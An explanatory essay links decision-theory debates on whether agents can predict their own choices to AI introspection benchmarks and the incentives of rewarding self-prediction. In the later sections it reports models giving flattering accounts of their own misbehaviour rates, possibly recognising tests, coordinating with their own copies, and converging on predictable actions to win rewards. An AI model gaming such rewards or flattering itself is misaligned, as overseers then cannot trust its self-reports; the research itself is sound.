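Suppose Anna is deciding between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Prague, and she prefers Lisbon. Someone offers her a ticket that pays €10 if she goes to Lisbon. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, points out that an agent in her position can combine either choice with buying or refusing the ticket. If the ticket costs €9.99, Anna does best to buy it and go to Lisbon, which gains her a cent. Buying is best at any price below €10, so her betting rate, the highest price she will pay divided by the prize, is 1. If betting rates are credences, Anna is certain that she will go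 to Lisbon.

Levi finds this result unacceptable. If Anna is certain of Lisbon, she has ruled out Prague, so she is no longer choosing between two cities. In every decision, an agent could regard only its best options as possible, and the rules of rational choice, which are meant for rejecting the others, would have nothing to reject. Levi avoids this by denying that Anna has a credence about her choice while she is making it, or at least one she can use to work out the value of anything. He calls any number she might still keep in her head a "useless epiphenomenon".

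Now suppose Anna is offered a ticket that pays €10 if she goes to Prague, and that Lisbon is worth €5 more to her than Prague. She should buy the ticket and go to Prague at any price below €5, so her betting rate for Prague is 0.5. Her rate for Lisbon was 1, so the two rates add up to 1.5, but credences in mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. If the prize for Prague rises to €100, she will pay up to €95, and the rate becomes 0.95. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on a present choice just adds a sum of money to one of the options. Anna's response may show how much she prefers Lisbon, but not where she expects to go.

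Anna can choose without estimating how likely she is to go to Lisbon. She only needs to compare how likely rain is if she goes there with how likely it is if she goes to Prague. This is why Spohn thought that an agent's probabilities for a choice it is still making have no useful role in deliberation.

### Replies from Joyce and Hájek

One objection is that Anna may have a credence that the bet fails to measure. A hot thermometer warms a thimbleful of water, but the water had a temperature before the thermometer went in. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose criticism Levi was answering, drew a similar conclusion about bets that change the probability of the event they are about. Levi replied that an ordinary bet could measure Anna's credence only if she had no control over where she went, in which case she would not be deliberating. This explains why the bet fails to measure her credence,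 but it doesn't show that she has none.

The decision theorist James Joyce also thinks Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) argues that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to what causes those acts, so she can create new evidence by making up her mind. Suppose Anna has chosen Lisbon on nine of her last ten free weekends. A friend should expect Lisbon again, but Anna can ignore the record, because if she settles on Prague, her decision is better evidence of where she is going than her past weekends are. Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. On this view, Anna does have credences about her choice, but they follow her decision and give her no reason for making it.

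Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, since Joyce calls a belief what Ramsey would have called an intention. They compare Anna's situation with the question "Do you believe it is raining?", which people answer by looking at the weather rather than examining their minds. If, while Anna is deciding, a friend asks where she will go, she answers by considering where to go. Liu and Price also show that whether an agent has credences about its own choices can depend on what we count as the agent. A person might carry a phone assistant that constantly updates probabilities for everything its owner may do. The person and the phone together would then have a credence about every choice, even if the person alone did not.

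In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) rejects the slogan altogether. He replies to the betting argument and several others, and warns that accepting the slogan would cause trouble elsewhere in probability theory. The textbook probability of rain given that Anna goes to Lisbon is the probability of "rain and Lisbon" divided by the probability of "Lisbon". If Anna has no probability for Lisbon, she has nothing to divide by, yet Spohn and Levi want her to use this conditional probability when she chooses. They could treat conditional probabilities as basic. Ramsey did something like this when he said we can have a degree of belief in one thing given another without a definite degree of belief in the other. That seems workable, but it means giving up the usual definition for every choice anyone makes.

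A more modest version of the slogan avoids this problem. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes it as the view that a deliberating agent should not take into account evidence about what she is likely to do. Anna could then have a credence of 0.9 that she will go to Lisbon, but she could not treat that credence as a reason to go. Joyce accepts something very close to this view, as do Liu and Price, which suggests that it is the part of the slogan worth keeping.

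### Choices that refer to themselves

Gaifman reached a similar rule by starting from paradoxes instead of bets. When Mr. Z. offers Adam a bonus for acting irrationally, a paradox arises because Adam's reason for choosing a box depends on whether that same choice is rational. Gaifman proposes a principle of acyclicity to exclude such reasons. Under this principle, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options but not, in any essential way, to the agent's choosing between them.

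Gaifman applies the principle to a more realistic case. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 for a couple of weeks and promises to pay it back with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people will do. Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably break his promise and predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. The table gives Gaifman's numbers for the possible outcomes if Eve lends the money. Refusing is worth 0 to her.

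| What Clive does | Value to Eve | Eve's own probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Does not repay | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Expected value of lending** | | **8.9** | **−3.3** |

Eve combines the two opinions, giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8 because of her record and her own a weight of 0.2. Lending is then worth

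0.8 × (−3.3) + 0.2 × 8.9 = −0.86,

so she should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra has wrongly predicted that she would lend, and deserves less weight, say 0.7. Lending is now worth

0.7 × (−3.3) + 0.3 × 8.9 = 0.36,

so Eve should lend. If she lends, Cassandra was right after all and deserves a weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse.

Gaifman argues that Eve cannot use Cassandra's advice to guide her choice and also use that choice as evidence of how reliable Cassandra is. She should leave the weight at 0.8 and refuse. Cassandra's prediction that Eve would lend then turns out false, which counts against Cassandra the next time someone asks for her advice. Anyone else could have used the prediction as usual, for example to warn Clive's bank, but Eve has to leave it out of her reasoning, though only while she is making this choice.

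The principle follows Bertrand Russell's treatment of the liar paradox. In 1908 Russell traced the liar and other paradoxes to a vicious circle, in which something is defined in terms of a collection that includes it. He banned such definitions by sorting propositions into levels, each of which can refer only to the levels below. To find out whether "The sentence on the blackboard is false" is true, we first need to know whether the sentence on the blackboard is true. If that is the same sentence, we never get an answer. Similarly, Eve needs to know how far to trust Cassandra before she can choose, but she can't know that until she knows what she will choose.

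Gaifman allows one exception. Someone may go to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, just so the friend will know she chose to come. Her reason refers to her own choice, but only as something for the friend to know, and this does not create a loop.

The probability that Eve will lend the money also refers to her choosing, so under Gaifman's principle she can't use it as a reason. This only partly supports Spohn and Levi, because Gaifman grants that assigning such probabilities is harmless as long as they don't affect the deliberation, which is the modest version of the slogan.

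### The crocodile as a game

Stamatios Gerogiorgakis argued in 2016 that the crocodile paradox is a counterexample to Gaifman's solution. He treats it as a game in which the parents choose one of two predictions and the crocodile chooses one of two acts. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by switching alone. Spalding reports that in this game's equilibrium, the parents say "You will devour our baby" and the crocodile does so.

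Some invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose the parents get 10 if the crocodile returns the baby. If it doesn't, they get 1 if they predicted correctly, because they then at least have a claim against the crocodile, and 0 otherwise. The crocodile gets 10 for eating the baby and loses 2 if it breaks its promise. Each cell gives the parents' payoff first.

| The parents' prediction | The crocodile returns the baby | The crocodile devours the baby |
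|---|---|---|
| "You will return our baby" | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| "You will devour our baby" | 10, −2 | 1, 8 |

The crocodile does better by eating the baby whatever the parents predict, so the parents do better by predicting that it will. They won't regret that prediction if the crocodile returns the baby instead. Gerogiorgakis admits that predicting the baby's return would avoid the paradox, and remarks that "a horrible end is better than an endless horror". But he finds it extremely implausible that any parent would endorse a strategy that gets the baby eaten.

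The loop arises after the gloomy prediction, when either act would break the promise. Gerogiorgakis says that each of the two pairs containing that prediction makes the other the best choice. He calls this a rationality gap, Gaifman's term for cases where "rational" and "irrational" fail to apply, much as "true" and "false" may fail to apply to the liar sentence. The parents made their prediction without estimating how likely they were to make it or citing their own choosing as a reason, so they obeyed both Spohn's rule and Gaifman's. Gerogiorgakis thinks they still ended up in a cycle.

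This argument does not seem to work, because nobody wants to leave an equilibrium. Suppose the parents have predicted that the crocodile will eat the baby, and it is about to do so. If it would do better by returning the baby, then eating it was never part of an equilibrium. If it would do worse, as in the table, it eats the baby and breaks its word, and the game ends. The promise requires the opposite of whatever the crocodile does, but the crocodile's preferences don't reverse in this way. A stronger conscience wouldn't change the outcome. If breaking the promise lowered its payoff by 100 instead of 2, it would lose 100 either way and still prefer to eat.

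Gerogiorgakis could instead require the crocodile to keep its promise. But then the crocodile would have no permissible act after the gloomy prediction, so that row of the table would contain no outcomes or payoffs, and the equilibrium would no longer exist.

The parents' reasoning isn't circular either. Mr. Z.'s bonus depended on Adam's reasons for choosing, whereas the crocodile's promise depends only on what the parents say and what happens to the baby. If the parents relied on the crocodile to keep its word, their mistake would be a false belief about the crocodile, of the kind Carroll's proof corrects. Gerogiorgakis's game shows that an agent whose reasons are acyclic can still face a promise that nobody can keep. This is consistent with Gaifman's principle, which restricts an agent's reasons and doesn't guarantee that others can keep their promises.

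### Forecasts and commitments

Rewarding an AI system for predicting its own actions is like giving it Anna's ticket for free. Anna could win by knowing herself well, or by naming a city and then going there.

"I'll be at the station at six" can be a forecast or a commitment. As a forecast, it reports what the speaker expects, perhaps because she always catches the same train. As a commitment, it gives her a reason to be there, and she may not have known where she would be at six until she said it. If she turns up on time, the statement was correct in either case.

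When a language model says that it will recommend Lisbon and then does, the scoring program records a 1 whether the statement was a forecast or a commitment. If the model had said "Prague" instead, it would still have favoured Lisbon if the statement was a mistaken forecast, but would have recommended Prague if it was a commitment. The reward cannot reflect this difference because it depends only on the prediction and recommendation that the model actually produced.

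Asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem. A model that honestly gives itself a 70 percent chance of recommending Lisbon has the same average Brier penalty as the honest rain forecaster, 0.21. If it says it is certain to recommend Lisbon and then always does, the penalty is 0. A commitment is meant to affect the outcome, so the honest 70 percent forecast no longer gets the best Brier score.

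A model may still be able to make a real forecast, because Levi's argument concerns a choice an agent is making now, while the trainer asks about a recommendation in a later message. Ramsey thought people could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" about their future actions, as long as they treated their future selves as separate. Gaifman makes a similar allowance for chance. If Eve decides to toss a coin, she can say that heads has a probability of one half, because she has already made her choice and the toss only carries it out. A model whose recommendation will come from random sampling could report its 70 percent in the same way.

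But a model might compare the two cities while answering the first question and choose Lisbon at that point. Its answer then announces a decision, and the later recommendation only carries it out. To find out whether the answer was a forecast, the trainer would also need to know what the model recommends when nobody asks it for a prediction first.

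## How do introspection benchmarks check a model's predictions about itself?

Researchers who test self-prediction usually ask for the prediction in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another, where the model can't see what it predicted. This prevents the model from choosing its behaviour to match its prediction, as Anna could by naming a city and going there, and the crocodile's contradiction can't arise. It is still hard to tell whether a correct prediction came from information that only the model has about itself or just from knowledge of how AI systems usually behave.

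### Two separate conversations

In *Looking Inward* (2025, first posted online in October 2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced a design that later studies have adapted. In one conversation, they ask a model to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and it might answer "Fuji". In another, they write "Suppose you were asked the following", repeat the sentence, and ask what the second character of the response would be. If the model answered "Fuji" in the first conversation, the correct prediction is "u".

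They ask about the second character because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the words "Suppose you were asked" and simply complete the sentence, without predicting anything. To name the second character, it has to take a further step. Other questions in the study are about whether the model would give an even or odd number, or favour the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions.

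The model must also reply immediately, without first writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). If it could write "Fuji" first, it would only have to read off a letter. For the real answer, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0. The software then always picks the most probable token.

Without special training, models were bad at predicting their own behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, not much better than always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, paired with the correct answers. On six kinds of task left out of the training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4 percent. A trainer using reinforcement learning could instead use the same comparison between prediction and behaviour as a reward.

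### Why this design cannot produce a crocodile

At temperature 0, the model's answer depends only on its parameters and its prompt, "Near the summits of Mount". The prompt contains neither the prediction nor any reward for it, so the model answers "Fuji" whether it predicted "u" or "v", and the prediction is either right or wrong. To prepare their training examples, Binder and colleagues collected the answers before they wrote the questions about them.

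A single conversation would not produce the crocodile paradox either, as long as the reward came after the action, but separate conversations also stop the prediction from changing the answer. In a shared conversation, a model that had predicted "v" could make the prediction correct by answering "Everest". When the conversations are separate, the prediction has to match what the model would have answered anyway, something the trainer in the two-city example could not observe.

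The design assumes that the model would have given the same answer if nobody had asked it for a prediction. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) similarly requires that when a model reports on its internal workings, the state it reports exists independently of the report and is not changed by it.

The assumption could fail in several ways, most simply if information passes from one conversation to the other. Some chatbots keep notes about earlier conversations, and a model that operates a computer could save its prediction to a file and read it later. The prediction would then be part of the model's input when it answers, and the model could choose an answer that matches or contradicts it.

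Training can break the assumption even without such a channel. If a trainer adjusts the model's parameters after each prediction, the next answer comes from a slightly different model. Geiping warns about "stale" training labels, which describe the model as it was before its parameters changed. Binder and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 70B gave slightly different answers after training, so they compared its predictions with the new answers.

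A model could also coordinate with itself. Two friends who lose each other in a department store may both head for the main entrance, each expecting the other to think of it. Similarly, a model that recognised a question from a self-prediction test could give the answer it would expect itself to have predicted. It could do this without any message passing between the conversations, because the same parameters produce both replies. The score would still have only one value, but it would no longer measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Binder and colleagues checked whether their training helped copies of a model coordinate with each other and found no consistent improvement.

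### Can another model predict it just as well?

Half of GPT-4o's predictions about itself were right, but it had been trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and perhaps anyone who studied them could have done as well. Binder and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4o had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks, so they trained a second model on the same facts about GPT-4o.

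Llama 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5 percent accuracy. GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers with only 31.8 percent accuracy, although it was the more capable model and was trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4 percent accuracy, while Llama predicted them with 36.6 percent. If one model were simply better at this kind of puzzle, it should have been the more accurate predictor of both models. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

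Binder and colleagues tested other explanations for why models predicted themselves better than outside models did. A shortage of examples didn't seem to explain it, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2 percent. The researchers also reworded questions about what "you" would do to ask about "another model", in case the original wording had confused the outside model. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9 to 35.7 percent, far below GPT-4's 48.6 percent for itself. Finally, they checked whether training had made the models' behaviour easier to predict. The advantage remained on new sets of prompts chosen so that trained and untrained models gave similarly varied answers.

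They also found that the trained models could partly predict how likely their different answers were. For example, if a model asked for the next animal in a list says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70 percent of the time. The training examples gave only the most probable answer to each question, not these probabilities. Yet on a task about animals, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour. A different model trained on Llama's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3. For Llama, the effect was weaker on other kinds of question.

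In a further experiment, the researchers took GPT-4o after its self-prediction training and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. None of these examples involved predictions. On questions where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent, so they had partly adjusted to the change even though nobody had told the model about it.

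Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. While working out its reply, it may internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". The model would only have to compute its answer to a shorter question, one that doesn't ask for a prediction, so it would avoid the endless regress of a program that has to simulate all its own behaviour before acting. This would also explain why the models failed when a prediction required them to simulate a long answer, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write.

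### A benchmark without the training

Newer models may be able to predict themselves without any special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested this with a set of 796 problems called Introspect-Bench, which has four tasks:

- **Predicting a word.** The model says which word will come at a given position in its answer to a question.
- **Predicting a decision.** The model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts how likely it would be to choose each option after reasoning step by step.
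- **Recognising a prompt.** The model sees one of its own responses and picks out which of several similar questions produced it.
- **Giving clues.** The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

Naphade and colleagues also didn't let models use chain of thought when making predictions. They chose open-ended questions and confirmed that different models answered them differently, so that a model couldn't score well by guessing what any AI system would say. Finally, they compared each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it.

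On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models did, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.021). Scores varied widely between tasks. Accuracy at predicting a word ranged from 38.2 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, while every model scored above 90 percent on the clues. Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another.

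For each dilemma, the researchers had the model reason through it ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options. They also asked it for an immediate opinion and, separately, for a prediction of what it would conclude after careful reasoning. They measured how far each of these answers was from the averaged probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned conclusions than the immediate opinions were.

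Naphade and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they treat it as definite proof that models have access to their own long-term behaviour. Asking a model what it would conclude after careful thought may simply make it consider the dilemma more carefully. Their own explanation of the mechanism seems similar. In another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this led to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

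The other tasks have similar problems. When asked to predict the first word of its answer, a model can ignore the instruction to predict and just start answering. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking about a single character. The clue-giving task doesn't separate the two conversations, because the fresh copy has to read the clues. It tests whether a model can communicate with itself rather than whether it can predict what it would have done anyway.

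The comparison between models is also weaker than Binder's, because Naphade and colleagues did not train the other models on the behaviour they had to predict. A model that hasn't been trained on Llama's behaviour will naturally be worse at predicting it than Llama is, and this alone doesn't show that Llama has privileged access to information about itself.

### The objection from similar models

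Suppose Anna predicts what people will order in a restaurant by imagining what she would order herself. She will do best with her own order, fairly well with a sister who shares her tastes, and badly with a stranger, because the method works better the more a person resembles her. Her success with her own order is real, but it comes from the same method she uses for everyone.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that in studies comparing one model with another, a model may predict itself better than it predicts a very different model because of similarity rather than introspection. To find out which, they recommend comparing the model with one that is almost identical to it.

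Researchers tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. In one experiment, they took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured the probability each model gave to each sentence. This shows directly which sentence the model was more likely to produce. They then asked the models questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model could introspect, its answers should have matched its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

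The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but there was no extra benefit when the two were the same model. A second experiment, in which the models had to choose the next word of a text, gave the same result, even when the text was nonsense with no right answer. The match was always weak. Even within a single model, the correlation between its answers about grammar and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

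Song and colleagues tested models without self-prediction training, and Binder's models also did badly before they had it, so these results don't refute Binder and colleagues. But they do point to a missing control in Binder's comparison. Llama 70B and GPT-4o are very different models, and Binder and colleagues did not train a near-twin of Llama on Llama's behaviour. If a near-twin had also reached 48 percent, it would be hard to call Llama's access privileged.

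The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is closer to a comparison of twins, since GPT-4o was almost the same model before and after the change. But it doesn't rule out the objection, because the researchers scored the changed model on questions where the two versions gave different answers. The versions were not similar on those questions, so even if the objection is right, we should expect the changed model's predictions to match its own answers best.

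In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) offers an interpretation consistent with both sets of results. Lindsey accepts that models are better at predicting themselves than at predicting other models, and attributes this to a model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. But Lindsey thinks none of these studies shows that a model is aware of its own processing. Anna can predict her order by imagining the menu, without observing how her mind works. Lindsey would call this self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

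Lindsey looked for such access by altering models' internal activity directly. The researcher finds a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, adds the pattern while the model is running, and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. When Lindsey injected the concept at the right place and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20 percent of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed it. This is better evidence of introspection than a correct prediction, because the researcher knows what caused the report, but noticing an injected concept is a different ability from knowing which city you would recommend.

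*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection roughly as a model learning about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper compares a model that fails this test to someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading that a researcher took during the night, which anyone else could have read, and correctly says they have a fever.

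They tried this definition on models' reports of their own temperature setting. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's from the same sentence, and no better than chance at either.

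Song, Lederman and colleagues acknowledge that Binder's result is evidence for privileged access. But an improvement in self-prediction after training does not by itself show such access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their behaviour. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two of the program's variables were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Training improved predictions of such effects, even for kinds of prompt absent from the training. Karvonen and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that the models use introspection or privileged access to make these predictions.

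*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. That is fair, and differences between the studies may explain part of the disagreement. A model can compute the second letter of a short answer while producing its reply, but it may have no comparable way to work out the probability it gives to a whole sentence, which the grammar experiment would have required.

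### Predicting habits instead of single answers

People who ask a model about itself usually want to know about its habits, such as whether it gives in when a user insists on something false. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations to test models' knowledge of these habits. Seven covered bias in decisions about loans and jobs, factual knowledge, giving in to users, exploiting a badly designed marking scheme, misusing tools, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar behaviour in fictional workplaces. The other two measured how often a model acting as an airline's agent broke company policy or passed the customer to a human.

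Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve models, counting three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The other six were small or medium-sized. Like Binder and colleagues, they measured the models' behaviour separately from asking about it. To test how often a model caves in, they had it answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with a user then insisting that a different option was correct. They recorded how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject, and separately asked it how often it would do so.

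Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 percent for every subject. Other models gave more varied answers, which Blandfort and Pawar scored by correlation. A model scores close to 1 if it predicts higher rates in the subjects where it caves in more often, and 0 if its predictions have no relation to its behaviour. The table shows the average score across models and evaluations.

| Information given | Who answers, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
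|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
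| The exact test questions | The other models, each about itself | +0.35 |

A plain self-report was almost useless, with a correlation of +0.04. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24. When the researchers instead asked what capable AI agents in general would do on the same questions, the correlation was +0.28. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so asking the model about itself had no measurable advantage over asking about AI agents in general.

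Other models' answers about themselves did better still, at +0.35. That figure is slightly inflated because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their separate errors. In another comparison, which avoids this problem, Blandfort and Pawar checked whose behaviour each model's answers about itself fitted best. The answers had a correlation of +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. If the models had been drawing on knowledge of themselves, the gap should have been much larger than 0.02.

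The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of +0.53. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for this shared behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still added a little information (+0.12). Some of that may be self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the questions well.

One clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models that had only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the exact questions. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that nobody should be reassured when a model says it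 would not do something. Asking a model about AI agents in general gives predictions that are at least as accurate, with less of this bias.

The frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones, although the margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest improvement. Some frontier models also never misbehaved in certain evaluations, which left no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar say they could not tell whether such a model was really so well behaved or had noticed that it was being tested. If it had noticed, its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere, and a prediction that matched that behaviour could still mislead.

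Binder's positive result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's mostly negative one. Binder's models had special training and predicted single answers, while most of Blandfort and Pawar's tests used models without that training and asked about rates over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a single answer because it computes that answer when it responds to the prompt, but that it never computes how often it gives in to users overall, so it has no such rate to report. They also fine-tuned models on the models' own records, but this gave only narrow gains and changed the behaviour the models were meant to predict.

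### What a high score shows

A high score on one of these benchmarks shows that a model's predictions matched its behaviour, but a model can sometimes score well without considering the particular question. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) point out that a model whose answers change in 5 percent of cases can score 95 percent by always predicting no change. They therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular question from the model's score.

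A score that beats this rule may still come from general knowledge. Suppose most language models recommend Lisbon for a weekend in spring and Prague for one in December. A model that has read a lot of text by other models could predict its own recommendation in both seasons without knowing anything specific about itself. It would score 1 each time, the same as a model that had worked out its own answer. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test whether another model with the same information and training can predict the first model's recommendations equally well.

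Someone who only wants to know which city a model will recommend can use a correct prediction whatever its source. The source matters when a model behaves differently from other models, because general knowledge then gives the wrong answer. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that other models' behaviour explains almost none of the reliable variation in how often an airline agent breaks company policy. Self-knowledge could have improved predictions most there, but the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of only +0.11 with what they did, even when they saw the exact opening of each task.

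## Does the reward push a model to make itself predictable?

The reward pushes a model to make itself predictable if training can change the model's actions as well as its predictions. A model that controls both can score better by acting more predictably, whereas a weather forecaster can't make the weather easier to forecast. This incentive follows from simple arithmetic, and researchers have seen models exploit a closely related one. It is much less clear whether the incentive has ever made a language model's choices more uniform.

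### What a habit is worth

Suppose a model recommends Lisbon 60 percent of the time and Prague 40 percent, and predicts its choice in a separate conversation. Its best guess is always "Lisbon", which is right 60 percent of the time. If it states a probability instead, the honest forecast of 0.6 for Lisbon has an average Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

Although better self-knowledge can't improve on either figure, the model can lower its penalty by recommending Lisbon more often. If it recommends Lisbon 90 percent of the time and forecasts 0.9, its average penalty falls to 0.09. If it always recommends Lisbon, its guess is always right and its penalty is 0.

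The average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the forecast and p is the real chance of the event. A rain forecaster controls only q, but a model predicting its own action also controls p through its policy. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting p honestly, but the model can also lower its penalty by moving p toward 0 or 1, where the second term disappears.

This can happen without the model planning it. Suppose the model predicts Lisbon with probability s. Recommending Lisbon earns an average reward of s, and recommending Prague earns 1 − s. If s is above one half, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to recommend Lisbon. "Lisbon" then becomes a better prediction, so training also raises s. The two tendencies strengthen each other until the model always predicts and recommends Lisbon. A model that started with a leaning towards Prague would end up always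 recommending Prague, whichever city suits the user better.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar loop in a comment on John_Maxwell's 2019 post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. A person often asks a prediction machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. This makes their behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and the behaviour becomes more regular still, though neither the person nor the machine is trying to bring this about.

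A trainer can break the loop by letting the reward adjust only the predictions. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) did this with a language model that had learned to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. The model was rewarded for stating a bias that fitted its own flips. A coin that always landed the same way would have earned the highest reward, but the training adjusted only the statements and included a penalty to keep the flips as they were. On the 40 coins used in this training, the R² between stated and actual biases rose from −0.23 to 0.65. A negative R² is worse than stating the average bias every time. For most of their tasks, Zeng and colleagues instead recorded the model's behaviour once, before training, and scored all later predictions against that record, so the model gained nothing by becoming more predictable.

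A model that can see its prediction can earn the full reward and still vary the city it recommends. It can predict Lisbon in 60 percent of conversations and Prague in the rest, and recommend the predicted city each time. Someone who sees only the recommendations notices no change. The model still chooses at random, but it now does so when it predicts, and then commits to that choice. So the reward makes a model's actions match its predictions, but it makes the model repetitive only when the prediction can't determine the action.

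### When being predictable is costly

A model loses no reward by always recommending Lisbon, but in rock-paper-scissors, favoring some throws over others can reduce its reward. Suppose a model earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its opponent knows how often it makes each throw, though not which one comes next, and always chooses the best reply. The model breaks even on average if it makes each throw a third of the time, and loses on average with any other mix.

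Now the model also receives a bonus, b, each time it correctly predicts its own throw. It makes the prediction in a separate conversation, and the opponent never sees the prediction. The best prediction is the model's most frequent throw, which earns an average bonus of b times the probability of that throw.

If the model starts to favour rock, the opponent will reply with paper. The model should therefore keep its scissors, which beat paper, and replace its own paper with rock first. Each percentage point it moves from paper to rock lowers its average game score by 0.01 and adds 0.01b in bonuses, so the move raises its total reward only if b is above 1. Once the model has no paper left, it throws rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third. Any further rock has to replace scissors, which lowers the game score by 0.02 per percentage point and raises the total reward only if b is above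 2.

| Policy | Average game result | Correct self-predictions | Total if b = 0.5 | Total if b = 1.5 | Total if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each throw one third of the time | 0 | 1/3 | **0.17** | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two thirds rock, one third scissors | −1/3 | 2/3 | 0.00 | **0.67** | 1.67 |
| Always rock | −1 | All | −0.50 | 0.50 | **2.00** |

The best policy is therefore to play the even mix when b is below 1, two thirds rock and one third scissors when b is between 1 and 2, and always rock when b is above 2. A small bonus does no harm here, but with a large one the best policy loses every game.

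Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the bonus is b × (1 − Brier penalty), where the Brier penalty is the sum of the squared errors for all three throws. An honest forecast then earns, on average, b times the sum of the squares of the three probabilities. When b passes 1.5, the best policy switches directly from an even mix of throws to always playing rock.

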